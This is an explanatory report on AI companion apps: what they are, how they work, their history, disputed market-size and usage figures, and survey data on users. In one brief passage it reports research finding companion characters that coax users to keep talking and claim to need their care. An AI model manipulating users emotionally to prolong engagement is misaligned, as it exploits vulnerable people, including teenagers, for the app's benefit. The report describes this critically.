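# AI companion apps: what drives their growth and whether the market will last

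## What is an AI companion app, and what would make the market durable?

An AI companion app is a phone app or website whose main product is ongoing conversation with an artificial character. The character may play a friend, a romantic partner, a mentor or a figure in a story. Users mostly write to it, though many apps now offer voice or video calls. Replika, Character.AI and PolyBuzz are among the better-known apps. Many companion apps are free to start and make money from subscriptions, virtual currency or advertising.

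Companion apps emerged in the late 2010s and grew fast after 2022, when developers could build them on large language models, the text-trained systems behind ChatGPT. Consumers are spending far more on the apps in 2026 than they did a year ago, but Character.AI, the best-known company in the field, has filed for bankruptcy. Whether the market will last can therefore mean whether consumers will keep spending or whether the companies will survive.

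Companion apps run on the same kind of model as general assistants (all-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude), but sell a different product. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) defines companions as the branch of conversational AI that offers social companionship, whether as friendship, mentorship, family or romance.

Companions and assistants also have different engineering goals. A good assistant gets the user to an answer quickly, whereas the Microsoft team behind XiaoIce, an early Chinese companion, wanted long conversations. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes scoring it by the average number of conversational turns per session, with a higher number being better. Practical skills such as ticket booking often lowered that score in the short run because users finished sooner. The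 team kept these skills because it expected a useful companion to earn trust and more conversation later.

### How a companion works

JanitorAI's *The Basics* is a guide to writing characters for its role-play site, where the user and the AI act out parts in a story. The writer fills a "personality" box with traits, appearance, backstory and sample dialogue, can add a scenario, and writes the character's opening message. A language model then uses that text to write each reply. The opening message is important because most models keep copying its style of speech. JanitorAI suggests keeping the permanent text under 2,500 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), because the model loses track of the chat sooner when the description is longer.

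A character amounts to a few pages of text. Almost anyone can write one, and a user can paste much the same description into a general assistant. Some people do roughly that. *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* (2026), an interview study, covers the 14 platforms its participants mentioned. It classes five of them as general-purpose models, and on four of the 14 the partner was only a temporary prompt.

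Memory takes more work to reproduce. A language model by itself retains nothing between replies, so the app has to send the past along with each new message. The user guide of Storychat, a story and role-play app, compares the space for this text to a desk. Once the desk is full, older papers fall off the edge, and the character loses the start of the conversation. Free users get 8,000 tokens of space, and subscribers on the top plan get 64,000. A slider goes up to a million, but each message costs more at higher settings because the model has more to read. Cheaper methods include keeping a running summary or pinning a few facts, such as a pet name or a promise, so that they never drop out.

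Replika users can see some of the app's stored memories in a tab and add their own, while a deeper system draws on patterns across the whole conversation history. To produce replies, Replika combines its own language models with other companies' models and scripted dialogue.

All 14 platforms in the privacy study offered text, ten also offered voice calls, and nine offered images. Replika shows its character as an animated figure in a room that the user can furnish, and gives it a diary. Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) argue in *Playing Games with My Heart* that such features strengthen the illusion that the character stays active while the app is closed.

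### The main kinds

Replika is the standard example of an app built around one lasting companion. The user answers a long survey, creates a single character and then customises it. Character.AI is a library of characters that users write and publish for other people to chat with. Users had made more than eighteen million characters by May 2026, according to *Explaining companion chatbot* (Rijo, 2026).

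Romantic and sexual apps form a large group. a16z's *100 gen ai Apps*, a ranking by a venture capital firm, lists CrushOn among the "uncensored" companion apps. BusinessGhana's *AI companion apps on track* (2025) reported that 17 percent of the active apps counted by the data firm Appfigures in mid-2025 had "girlfriend" in their name. Interactive stories put the plot first and give the user a part in it. Storychat leans this way, and Character.AI has a feature called Stories. Under-18s will keep access to Stories as the company closes open-ended chat to them, according to Hwb, the Welsh government's education site.

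These kinds overlap in practice. Rauh and colleagues planned to study apps with a single companion, but widened their scope after finding that most apps sold as "companions" allow several characters. Nomi starts users with one companion and offers more to subscribers. Paradot opens with character creation, then prominently offers characters made by other users. Linky combines a character marketplace with daily tasks, slot-machine games and messages from what appear to be other humans, so it resembles a dating app and a casino as well as a companion app.

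### From XiaoIce to Grok

People confided in chatbots long before anyone marketed them as companions. ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum published at MIT in 1966, turned users' sentences back into questions, yet users opened up to it. XiaoIce, which Microsoft launched in China in May 2014, brought chatbots to commercial scale. It ran inside messaging services such as WeChat, and its dialogue manager chose at each turn between open chat and more than 230 specialised skills. Zhou and colleagues reported that it had gained 660 million "active users" since launch, by which they meant subscribed users. Rijo notes that the operator has never had that figure audited.

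Replika followed in 2017. Its maker, Luka, built it after the company's founder had trained a model on the messages of a friend who had died. In April 2020, at the height of the pandemic, people downloaded it half a million times, more than in any previous month. Replika now advertises more than 42 million users worldwide, but this too is a running total and doesn't show how many people still use the app.

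Two former Google researchers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel de Freitas, founded Character.AI in 2021 and opened a public test version in September 2022. Its product was a library of user-made characters, and many smaller developers soon offered something similar. JanitorAI, SpicyChat and CrushOn all entered a16z's ranking of the most-visited AI websites in early 2024. Rauh and colleagues cite a count of 16 active companion apps in 2022, 86 in 2024 and 337 in July 2025. These counts don't give a failure rate because they cover only surviving apps. Appfigures, which supplied the 2025 figure, left out apps that had launched and then disappeared from the stores.

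A large AI company entered the market directly in July 2025, when Elon Musk's xAI added animated companions to its general assistant, Grok, for paying subscribers. Engadget's *Grok's AI chatbot now includes companions for you to 'romance'* (2025) identified the first two as Ani, an anime-style woman, and Rudy, a foul-mouthed red panda.

### Which apps count

Grok is a useful test of definitions, because lawmakers and market trackers sort it differently. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot by what the system can do. It must give adaptive, human-like responses and be "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship across multiple interactions. The law exempts three groups:

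- bots used only for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical assistance;
- video-game characters that can talk only about the game and not about topics such as mental health or sex;
- stand-alone voice speakers that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to stir emotion.

Appfigures defines AI companion apps as those that offer premade or user-made characters "meant to embody an actual personality". It counts 337 active, revenue-earning apps, excluding general chatbots such as ChatGPT and Grok.

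Grok is a companion chatbot under California's definition, because its character Ani easily fits the wording and people hardly use a chatbot that offers a romantic partner only for productivity. But Appfigures' tally leaves Grok out, and no total for companion apps includes what subscribers pay for Ani.

ChatGPT is harder to classify. Crowell & Moring's *California's Chatbot Bill May Impose Substantial Compliance Burdens on Many Companies* warned that the state's definition might capture ordinary virtual assistants. New York's test is narrower, as *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700* covers only systems that retain information about the user, ask unprompted questions about emotions and sustain a dialogue on personal matters. It also exempts systems designed and marketed primarily for efficiency, research or technical help, which a general assistant could plausibly claim to be. Future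 of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025) also reads California's definition as slightly broader, because it mentions neither stored history nor unsolicited prompts. New York's law would exclude a role-play app that kept no history and never asked how the user felt, even though the app would belong in Appfigures' count.

Market figures depend heavily on how companion apps are defined. Rijo reports that Deepsee.io, an advertising-quality firm, counted 4,346 companion apps in 2026, more than twelve times the Appfigures count from a year earlier. The market can't have grown that much in a year. Sensor Tower, another tracker, also separates companions from assistants (Ma, 2026, *State of AI Apps 2026*). The companion totals from Appfigures and Sensor Tower therefore measure a set of apps rather than how many people talk to an AI for company.

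### The basic measures

A hypothetical app shows how the usual business figures are related. In January, 10,000 people install it. In February, advertising brings in another 10,000, and 1,000 of the January group still use it.

| Measure | What it means | The invented app in February |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly active users | Different people who open the app at least once in the month | 10,000 new + 1,000 from January = 11,000 |
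| Retention (30 days) | Share of new users who still use the app after 30 days | 1,000 of 10,000 = 10% |
| Gross revenue | What consumers pay | 300 subscribers × $10 = $3,000 |
| Net revenue | What the developer keeps after the app store's fee, here 30% | $2,100 |
| Churn | Share of paying subscribers who cancel in the period | 60 of 300 = 20% |
| Inference cost | Computing cost of producing the AI's replies | 2.2 million replies × $0.0005 = $1,100 |

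Monthly active users rose by 10% from January to February, although 90% of new users had left. An app can look healthy by this measure as long as it keeps paying to attract new users.

After paying for inference, the app has $1,000 left for the month. If advertising cost 20 cents per new user, or $2,000 in total, the app lost $1,000. Whether the advertising was a mistake depends on churn. At a steady 20 percent a month, the average subscription lasts five months (1 ÷ 0.2) and brings in $35 net. At 10 percent, it lasts ten months and brings in $70. Comparing the revenue from one user with the cost of that user is called unit economics.

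Inference cost can change the result just as much, because free users generate replies too. If the developer gives everyone a longer memory and this doubles the cost of each reply, inference comes to $2,200, which is more than net revenue before any advertising. Costs can also fall. The chipmaker AMD reports that moving to its hardware halved Character.AI's cost per token.

Subscriptions and virtual currency are both kinds of in-app purchase. Hwb describes Replika's "gems", a virtual currency that users buy mostly with real money and spend on clothes, room settings and personality traits for the character. Published revenue totals are not always comparable, because Appfigures' *Just how Big is the Market for AI Avatars?* gives net revenue unless it specifies otherwise, while news stories often quote consumer spending, which is gross.

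Early figures are also inflated by the novelty effect, in which people use or enjoy a product more only because it is new to them, until they get used to it. Many of the 9,000 who left the invented app may just have satisfied their curiosity. Anyone who judged demand by their enthusiasm in the first week would have badly overestimated it.

The XiaoIce team averaged its conversation scores over one to six months, mainly because bland replies that prompt another message can raise the score briefly but drive people away later. A long window also lets some of the novelty wear off. Zhou and colleagues published extracts from one user's conversations with the chatbot over about two months. He began by testing its functions, was discussing his favourite manga within two weeks, and by the seventh week was talking to it almost every day. His interest grew as the novelty wore off, but he is a single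 user whom the developers picked as an illustration.

### What "durable" can mean

Calling the market durable may mean that people will keep wanting AI companionship, that a separate category of apps will keep providing it, or that today's companies will survive. Different evidence would count against each of these claims.

The claim about the need would be doubtful if total use of AI for company, across companion apps and general assistants, fell and stayed down among people who had already tried it, with too few newcomers to make up the loss. A drop in companion-app downloads would not be enough, because the users might have moved to ChatGPT. Continued use does not clearly prove the need either, since the apps' design may account for some of it. Chen and Hiniker studied 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions, and found characters that coaxed users to keep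 talking and said they needed the users' care.

Demand for AI companionship could also persist while companion apps fail, if users move to general-purpose assistants. Some people already use assistants this way. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), an analysis of a Reddit community devoted to AI partners, found that ChatGPT was the companion system in 36.7 percent of cases, compared with 2.6 percent for Character.AI and 1.6 percent for Replika. One forum doesn't represent all users, and a single snapshot can't show a trend. A sustained fall in companion apps' share of the time and money people spend on artificial company, while assistants' share rose, would be evidence against the category's durability.

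Closures, bankruptcies and rapid turnover among the top earners suggest that individual companies may not last, even in a year when total spending grows. Character.AI's bankruptcy, for example, gives little reason on its own to think that people have tired of talking to characters. Ma describes companion apps as a fragmented field with no settled leader, so more turnover would not be surprising. A company can also outlive its category by changing what it sells. According to its 2026 store listing, Replika offers internet access and image generation alongside companionship, which makes it somewhat more like a general assistant, so its maker, Luka, could prosper even if the companion category did not last.

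## How large is the market, and how fast is it growing?

Consumers spent about $330 million on AI companion apps through Apple's and Google's app stores in the first half of 2026. That is four times the published total for the first half of 2025, but the earlier total probably covers a narrower set of apps, so a safer estimate is that spending tripled.

Nearly all the figures come from Appfigures and Sensor Tower. The Appfigures numbers for 2025 first appeared in a TechCrunch article, which BusinessGhana republished. Ma gives Sensor Tower's total for the first quarter of 2026, and the Korean technology site DigitalToday gives the growth from the previous quarter. Amounts marked "derived" were calculated using a published growth rate.

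| Period | Tracker | Spending | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2023 | Sensor Tower | at most $12.5 million (derived) | – |
| First half of 2024 | Appfigures | $50 million (derived) | 32 million (derived) |
| First half of 2025 | Appfigures | $82 million | 60 million |
| All years to July 2025 | Appfigures | $221 million | 220 million |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | Sensor Tower | $115 million (derived) | – |
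| First quarter of 2026 | Sensor Tower | $150 million | – |
| First half of 2026 | Appfigures | $327.6 million | – |

Sensor Tower also found that monthly revenue doubled between January and August 2026, which means it grew about 10 percent a month. At that pace, revenue of $150 million in the first quarter would rise to about $200 million in the second, for a half-year total of about $350 million. The Appfigures total is 7 percent lower, which is close for two independent estimates. By August, consumers would have been spending about $90 million a month.

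### Threefold or fourfold?

Consumer spending has grown 4.0-fold, from $82 million to $327.6 million, if both figures are gross. But Appfigures normally reports net revenue, and the TechCrunch article doesn't specify whether the $82 million is gross or net. If it is what developers kept after a 30 percent store fee, consumers had paid $117 million, and spending has grown 2.8-fold.

The lifetime total suggests that the $82 million was gross revenue, not net. TechCrunch called the $221 million "consumer spending", a term that Appfigures' *AI Apps in 2025* uses alongside gross revenue. If the $82 million were net, consumers would have paid $117 million in the first half of 2025 and, since revenue had grown by 64 percent in a year, about $71 million in the first half of 2024. That would leave only $33 million of the lifetime total for the second half of 2024 and all earlier years, which is far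 too little given that the half-years before and after the second half of 2024 would have been worth $71 million and $117 million.

If the $82 million was gross (before fees), $89 million remains for the same periods, which is plausible. The 2025 and 2026 figures were therefore probably both gross. If developers had kept $327.6 million after fees, consumers would have paid $468 million, a third more than Sensor Tower's figures imply.

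This test relies on inconsistent figures. BusinessGhana reports that downloads rose by 88 percent and revenue by 64 percent, so revenue per download must have fallen. But it also reports that revenue per download more than doubled, from $0.52 to $1.18. These figures can't all have been calculated on the same basis, and if the 64 percent is wrong, the net reading becomes possible again.

The totals rose fourfold, but part of that rise may also come from a looser definition of a companion app. The 2026 total combines romantic and general apps, which the 2025 total did not separate. New launches are real growth, and 128 of the 337 apps that Appfigures counted in 2025 had launched that year. Indicator's *AI companion apps are a nonconsensual nightmare* puts the number in the stores at almost 500.

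Sensor Tower's series suggests that Appfigures' 2025 total covered too few apps. DigitalToday reports growth of about 30 percent in the first quarter of 2026, the fastest of any type of generative AI app. Working back from that quarter's $150 million puts the first half of 2025 at about $120 million at that growth rate, or about $145 million at the average rate since early 2023, about 23 percent a quarter. Both estimates are well above Appfigures' $82 million, although the two firms nearly agree for 2026. Either revenue rose sharply in late 2025 or Appfigures covered fewer apps in its earlier count. Sensor Tower's figures imply that spending grew between 2.4-fold and 2.9-fold over the year.

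Even the lower figure is fast growth, and most of it seems to come from higher revenue per user rather than from new users. Ma notes that revenue is growing much faster than the number of users. Between early 2023 and early 2026, companion app revenue rose 12-fold, while revenue from all generative AI apps rose more than 32-fold, to $1.9 billion a quarter. Companion apps' share of that revenue fell from about a fifth to 8 percent.

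### What the trackers miss

Apple and Google don't publish what each app earns, so tracking companies estimate it. Typically, some developers share their actual sales with these companies, which use the figures to estimate how much an app earns at a given rank in the store's charts. *AI on Mobile Skyrockets*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes Sensor Tower's estimates as combining proprietary data with data from developers. The estimates cover downloads, hours of use and in-app purchases in Apple's and Google's stores, but exclude advertising revenue and all other app stores.

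The second omission matters most in China, where Android users download apps from domestic stores. Maoxiang, a companion app from TikTok's owner ByteDance, topped Sensor Tower's revenue ranking of AI apps on Chinese iPhones in the first quarter of 2026. It has taken in more than $22 million on iPhones since its launch in March 2024, according to *字节最没存在感APP，年轻人抢着充钱* (2026), an article on the Chinese business-news site 虎嗅网. That sum excludes Android payments and advertising income.

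Websites are a larger gap in the data. *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (2025) examined 110 companion platforms and estimated their worldwide traffic at between 1.1 and 2.2 billion visits a month, a range so wide that the scale of web use remains poorly known. Web use is also growing. DigitalToday reports that the Korean app Zeta had 87 percent more web-only users in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and 81 percent more app-only users. Zeta's financial accounts, covered in a later section, are a better guide to its income than any tracker.

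Store data can also mislead about a single app. If a developer persuades subscribers to pay on its website, its store revenue falls even though nobody has cancelled. The technology site MacTrast mentions regulatory changes to the App Store's business model in 2026, and rules that make outside payment easier would increase the amount of spending that trackers don't count. The totals in the table are therefore best read as a minimum for worldwide spending. They are a less reliable guide to growth, since the share of payments made outside the stores may be changing.

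Card data could fill part of the gap. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) has long ranked AI products by Similarweb's count of web visits and Sensor Tower's count of mobile users. In October 2026 it added a ranking by US consumer card spending, using data from the research firm YipitData. But *The Top 100 Gen AI Consumer Apps* (Moore, 2026) explains that a16z now excludes products designed mainly for sexual content, which it treats as a separate category. The firm warns that the change "should not be interpreted as a decrease in demand".

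Card data would have been most useful for the excluded products, because app stores restrict explicit content and many services that offer it sell on the web. Earlier editions ranked sites such as CrushOn, so a drop in the number of companion products on the list since then does not necessarily mean that people use them less. Andreessen Horowitz also has a financial interest in the field it ranks, because it invested in Character.AI.

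### Where the money goes

Romantic apps took in $162.8 million in the first half of 2026 and general ones $164.8 million, according to Appfigures. The romantic share of spending is thus about half, though far fewer than half of apps have "girlfriend" in their name. That share may understate demand for romance, because when a user has a romantic relationship with a character on a general app, the payment counts as general.

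BusinessGhana reports that the top 10 percent of AI companion apps took 89 percent of revenue in 2025. If that share held in the first half of the year, about 34 apps shared $73 million, an average of $2.1 million each. The other 300 or so shared $9 million, or about $5,000 a month each before the store's fee, advertising and computing costs. Only 33 apps had passed $1 million in lifetime consumer spending. Appfigures left out failed apps, and including them would lower the typical result further.

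Despite this concentration, no single app dominates. DigitalToday names PolyBuzz and Chai as the highest earners in early 2026, followed by Zeta. By contrast, ChatGPT earns about 60 percent of the revenue of all generative AI apps, according to MacTrast. A new companion app can apparently still become one of the top earners quickly, as Zeta did within two years of its launch in April 2024.

Downloads are a poor guide to an app's revenue. By October 2025, Character.AI had 57 million downloads but only $11.5 million in net revenue, or about 20 cents per download. The category as a whole had earned about 70 cents net per download, or about a dollar gross.

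### Did Americans spend 6.7 billion hours in one quarter?

One claim is that Americans spent 6.7 billion hours on AI companion apps in a single quarter. DatingNews, which covers the dating industry, cites Sensor Tower's 2026 report for a much lower figure of 705 million hours, up from about 580 million in the first quarter of 2025. Time on dating and social discovery apps fell from 330 million hours to 280 million.

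Dividing each total by the number of possible users shows which is believable. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) found that 3 percent of US adults said in February 2026 that they ever used Character.AI, which is about 8 million of 270 million adults. Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* found that over half of teenagers used companions at least a few times a month, which adds roughly 11 million.

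There are also two higher estimates. Sensor Tower found that 12 percent of 18-to-24-year-olds had used a companion app in the past three months, and applying that rate to all adults gives 32 million users. This is generous, since Pew found that Character.AI use falls from 7 percent among adults under 30 to 1 percent among those over 50. The broadest estimate is from the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) at Elon University, which found that 27 percent of online adults, or about 70 million people, have social interactions with AI. That includes people who only use general assistants.

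| Assumed users | Daily use each, if 6.7 billion hours | Daily use each, if 705 million hours |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million: adults who ever use Character.AI | 9.2 hours | 58 minutes |
| 19 million: the same adults plus regular teenage users | 3.9 hours | 25 minutes |
| 32 million: 12 percent of all adults | 2.3 hours | 15 minutes |
| 70 million: online adults who use any AI socially | 1.1 hours | 7 minutes |

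For 6.7 billion hours to be right, 19 million people would have to average nearly four hours a day on companion apps. Some users certainly chat for hours every day, but the average also includes those who open the app only a few times a month. The lower total requires about 25 minutes a day, which is heavy but believable use. For comparison, *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's users average about 215 minutes a month, or 7 minutes a day.

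The larger figure is also hard to reconcile with worldwide use. Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026) projected 36 billion hours on all generative AI apps in the first half of 2026, or about 18 billion a quarter. If the larger figure were right, Americans' use of companion apps would account for more than a third of those hours, although the category earns only 8 percent of the revenue. Companion websites would not make up the difference. *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* gives an average of 3.5 minutes a session, so even 2.2 billion visits a month come to less than 400 million hours a quarter worldwide.

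Some coverage blurs the line between companions and assistants. The headline of GDA's *Los estadounidenses pasan más del doble de tiempo con asistentes virtuales* (2026), a Latin American newspaper report on the same Sensor Tower research, refers to "virtual assistants", but the article is about companions. Counting assistants as well would still not be enough to support the claim. If every adult who ever uses ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude spent the average time on it that Huang gives, their total would be about 1.7 billion hours a quarter.

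The GDA article also says Americans spend "more than double" the time on AI companions that they spend on dating apps. That fits 705 million hours, which is 2.5 times the dating total, whereas 6.7 billion would be 24 times. The 6.7 billion figure is not a credible measure of companion app use. It may come from a misplaced decimal point, since 670 million is close to Sensor Tower's figure.

Based on the 705 million hours, American use grew by about 22 percent in a year. DatingNews also reports that worldwide time on companion apps more than doubled in the first half of 2026, but this may be a misreading, because Sensor Tower's own release gives the doubling for all generative AI apps. If use grew by only about a fifth in the United States, the largest market for AI apps, much of the rise in spending there must have come from users spending more per hour of use.

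### Beside dating apps and mobile games

Americans already spend more time on companion apps than on dating apps, but companion apps earn far less. Match Group, which owns Tinder and Hinge, reported revenue of about $3.5 billion for 2024, or about $1.75 billion per half-year. That is about five times what all companion apps took through the app stores in the first half of 2026. Companion apps' lead in hours also partly reflects how they work rather than how popular they are. Sensor Tower points out that a successful match takes the user off a dating app, while a relationship with a companion continues inside the app.

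Mobile games are a closer comparison for role-play apps, which also sell entertainment and virtual currency. Games earned $81.8 billion in 2025, according to Sensor Tower data cited in Dubach's *Where Mobile Money Goes Now*. Companion apps earned $327.6 million in six months, less than 1 percent of what games earn in the same length of time.

Game revenue fell by 4.5 percent in the second quarter of 2026, to $19.2 billion (Schwarzenbach, *App Store-Umsätze*, 2026). Companion apps can explain little of this decline. The drop was about $900 million, while spending on companion apps rose by less than $250 million over the entire half-year, and not all of that can have come from gamers.

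Consumers spent $43.5 billion in apps across both stores in the first quarter of 2026, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *Global IAP revenue hits $43.5B in Q1 2026*. Companion apps accounted for about 0.34% of that. A category this small could keep growing quickly, or lose most of its revenue, without much effect on total app spending.

### What the forecasts count

Long-range forecasts put the market far above estimates of consumer spending. Grand View Research, a market research firm, valued the AI companion market at about $28 billion in 2024 and predicted that it would reach about $141 billion by 2030. Yet Appfigures estimates that consumers spent $1.4 billion on AI apps of every kind in 2024, including ChatGPT. Grand View's 2024 figure is about 20 times that amount, and more than 100 times the total that consumers had spent on companion apps through the app stores by July 2025.

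Websites and Chinese Android stores can't plausibly account for such a large gap, so the forecast must use a much wider definition that includes other kinds of product. Even if it is accurate for that wider group, it isn't evidence about companion apps.

If revenue stayed at its August level for the rest of 2026, consumers would spend about $900 million on companion apps that year. Spending would then have to multiply by about 3.5 every year for four years to reach $141 billion by 2030. That is 84 percent of the $167 billion that consumers spent in all mobile apps in 2025, according to Sensor Tower's *Boosted by Gen-AI Services, Consumers Spent More Money in Apps than Games* (2026).

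Short-range projections, by contrast, have been too low. In August 2025, BusinessGhana reported that companion apps were on track for "over $120 million" by the end of the year. They had already taken in $82 million by June, so they could have reached $120 million even if revenue had fallen by more than half in the remaining six months. Sensor Tower's figures imply that they took in about $115 million in the last three months of the year alone.

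## Who uses AI companions, and for what?

Survey estimates of how many Americans use AI for company vary widely. The lowest is 4 percent, for adults who use chatbots for companionship, and the highest is 72 percent, for teenagers who have ever tried an AI companion, under a definition that can include ChatGPT. Users tend to be young, and many have a human partner. Men and women use companions at fairly similar rates. Teenagers most often say they use companions for entertainment, but the conversations that Character.AI users have shared with researchers contain a great deal of romance and emotional support. Such conversations make up only a few percent of use on ChatGPT and Claude.

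### Teenagers

The most quoted survey is *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025), which the US nonprofit Common Sense Media published in July 2025. The research institute NORC questioned 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 that April and May. Seventy-two percent said they had used an AI companion at least once, and 52 percent said they used one at least a few times a month. Thirteen percent used one every day, which would be about 2.7 million teenagers nationwide.

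Respondents first read a definition of companions as "digital friends or characters", with Character.AI and Replika as examples. Under this definition, using ChatGPT or Claude as a companion could also count, but homework help and plain question-answering did not. The examples of companion use included chatting about your day, so a teenager who had once told ChatGPT about a bad day at school could correctly answer yes.

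Robb himself has doubts about the result. He told Education Week (2025) that some teenagers may have confused companions with the language models that power them, although he thought many probably were using companions.

On a narrower question in the same survey, a much lower share of teenagers, 33 percent, said they used companions for any kind of social interaction or relationship. Respondents could choose several answers. Eighteen percent practised conversation with companions, 12 percent sought emotional or mental health support, 12 percent did role play, 9 percent had a companion as a friend, and 8 percent used one for romance or flirting. Forty-six percent viewed companions as a tool or program.

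Pew Research Center asked teenagers about AI chatbots rather than companions. Silberling (2026), in *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support*, reports that 16 percent used chatbots for casual conversation and 12 percent for emotional support or advice. Robb and Mann's survey also found that 12 percent sought emotional support from companions. The two surveys' results are similar when the question names a specific purpose, though they seem far apart on how many teenagers use AI for company.

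Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) reports a March 2026 survey of 1,204 children aged 9 to 17. The survey's definition of AI was broad and named no companion apps, so the results can't show whether companion use has risen since 2025. Among the 86 percent of children who used AI, 37 percent had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it, and 40 percent had used it to practise conversations or social skills.

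The 37 percent equals about 32 percent of all children, well above Pew's 12 percent for emotional support. Occasional use explains part of the gap, since more than a third of those children discussed their feelings with AI less than once a month. Only 13 percent of AI users did so every week. When asked whom they would go to first with a personal problem, 56 percent of all children chose a trusted adult, 32 percent a friend and 5 percent a chatbot.

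### Adults

One in ten US adults uses chatbots for emotional support, while 42 percent use them to search for information, according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026). Pew surveyed 5,119 adults from 17 to 23 February 2026. The Next Web (2026) puts the share who use chatbots for companionship at 4 percent, or about 11 million people, not many more than the roughly 8 million who ever use Character.AI.

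Three months later, an Elon University survey found that 27 percent of online adults used AI for social, emotional or personal purposes. The pollster YouGov screened 4,268 people, then gave the full questionnaire to 1,000 who used AI in these ways. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) lists seven qualifying uses, including romantic chat, role play and company when lonely, but also advice on personal matters and amusement.

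Shimabukuro (2026), in a blog post written with help from Claude, argues that counting people who use AI for amusement makes the category too wide, because it would include anyone who asks ChatGPT for a funny poem. Shimabukuro also notes that the report doesn't give the number of people who qualified through amusement alone. The criticism is fair, and much of the group's AI use is practical. According to the university's announcement, *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026), 67 percent had used AI for health and lifestyle advice and 41 percent for advice on money.

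Still, a third of the group considered their AI a friend. That is about 9 percent of online adults, close to Pew's 10 percent for emotional support and about twice its figure for companionship. The friend and companionship figures need not conflict, because someone may well call a chatbot a friend without thinking of it as a source of companionship.

### Romantic companions

The highest estimates for adults come from research on romance. *Secret Soulmates* (Willoughby, Carroll and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,431 Americans aged 18 to 30 who were dating, engaged or married. It is a joint project of the Wheatley Institute at Brigham Young University and the Institute for Family Studies, both of which work to strengthen marriage and family life. Respondents reported how often they had chatted with an AI companion that acts like a committed romantic partner, on a four-point scale from "never"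 to "often". Fifteen percent answered "often", and another 34 percent had at least tried it.

The survey did not define "often", but the researchers take it to mean at least once a month, based on other surveys. One of these, a Gallup poll of 2,500 people aged 18 to 28, found that 10 percent had used a chatbot as a girlfriend or boyfriend in the past month. Gallup's figure is easier to interpret because Gallup asked about a specific period.

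The 15 percent may well be too high. Respondents came from commercial online panels, which tend to overstate rare behaviour among young adults because some members click through the questions carelessly. The researchers used attention checks to remove careless answers, but the final sample still looks unusual. About 15 percent of respondents described themselves as completely or mostly homosexual, far more than in most surveys of young Americans. The report also gives two different figures for the share of regular users who find it easier to discuss their feelings with an AI than with people, 68 percent in its summary and 88 percent in the main text.

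Another reason for caution is that only about a fifth of adults under 30 get emotional support from chatbots at all, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026). It would be odd if almost as many young adults with a human partner often chatted with an AI partner.

An earlier survey of 3,000 people, the Wheatley Institute's *Virtual Valentines* (2025), found that nearly one in five US adults had chatted with an AI romantic partner at least once. That figure includes people who tried it a single time out of curiosity, which may explain part of the gap with Pew's 4 percent.

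Even if the 15 percent figure is right, it doesn't measure how many people are customers of romantic apps, because respondents to the 2026 survey used ChatGPT most, and some also used Gemini or Grok.

### How the definition changes the rate

| Who | What counts as use | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teenagers, 2025 | Ever used a companion, including ChatGPT in that role | 72% | Robb and Mann |
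| Teenagers, 2025 | The same, at least a few times a month | 52% | Robb and Mann |
| Partnered adults aged 18–30, 2026 | Ever chatted with a romantic AI companion | 49% | Willoughby and colleagues |
| Online adults, 2026 | Any of seven personal uses, including amusement | 27% | Imagining the Digital Future Center |
| Adults under 30, 2026 | Emotional support from a chatbot | about 20% | Pew Research Center |
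| Partnered adults aged 18–30, 2026 | "Often" chat with a romantic AI companion | 15% | Willoughby and colleagues |
| Teenagers, 2025 | Use a companion every day | 13% | Robb and Mann |
| All adults, 2026 | Emotional support from a chatbot | 10% | Pew Research Center |
| Teenagers, 2025 | Have a companion as a friend | 9% | Robb and Mann |
| All adults, 2026 | Companionship from a chatbot | 4% | The Next Web, reporting Pew |
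| All adults, 2026 | Ever use Character.AI | 3% | Pew Research Center |

The number of AI companion users depends heavily on whether occasional use counts. In the 2025 survey, 72% of teenagers had tried a companion, but only 13% used one daily. The number depends about as much on what people use the AI for, because far more people talk to an AI about something personal than regard it as company.

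Most rows in the table count the use of any chatbot, so they reflect the need for AI companionship rather than the market for companion apps. Two sources come closer to measuring that market. Pew asked about Character.AI, though that is only one app, and Sensor Tower puts recent use of companion apps among 18-to-24-year-olds at 12 percent.

### Age, sex, relationships and loneliness

Use differs most clearly by age. Adults under 30 are about twice as likely as adults overall to get emotional support from a chatbot, and Character.AI's users are younger still. Among children, though, use rises with age. In Common Sense Media's 2026 survey, 29 percent of AI users aged 9 to 12 had discussed their feelings or problems with AI, compared with 48 percent of those aged 16 and 17.

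For *The Rise of AI Companions* (not the Elon report of the same name), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants had used the app for more than a month and talked to at least three characters. Three-quarters were 35 or younger, and 7 percent were over 50. The study excluded minors, so the app's full audience is probably younger.

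Differences between the sexes are small and inconsistent. Teenage girls were slightly more likely than boys to have used a companion; 25 percent of girls and 31 percent of boys never had. Among partnered young adults, more than one in six men often chatted with a romantic AI, and men's rates for romantic and sexual uses were generally about five percentage points higher than women's. Zhang and colleagues' sample was 48.5 percent male, 46.2 percent female and 5.1 percent non-binary. Men and women in it were about equally likely to name companionship as their main purpose, while non-binary users were about 18 percentage points more likely to do so.

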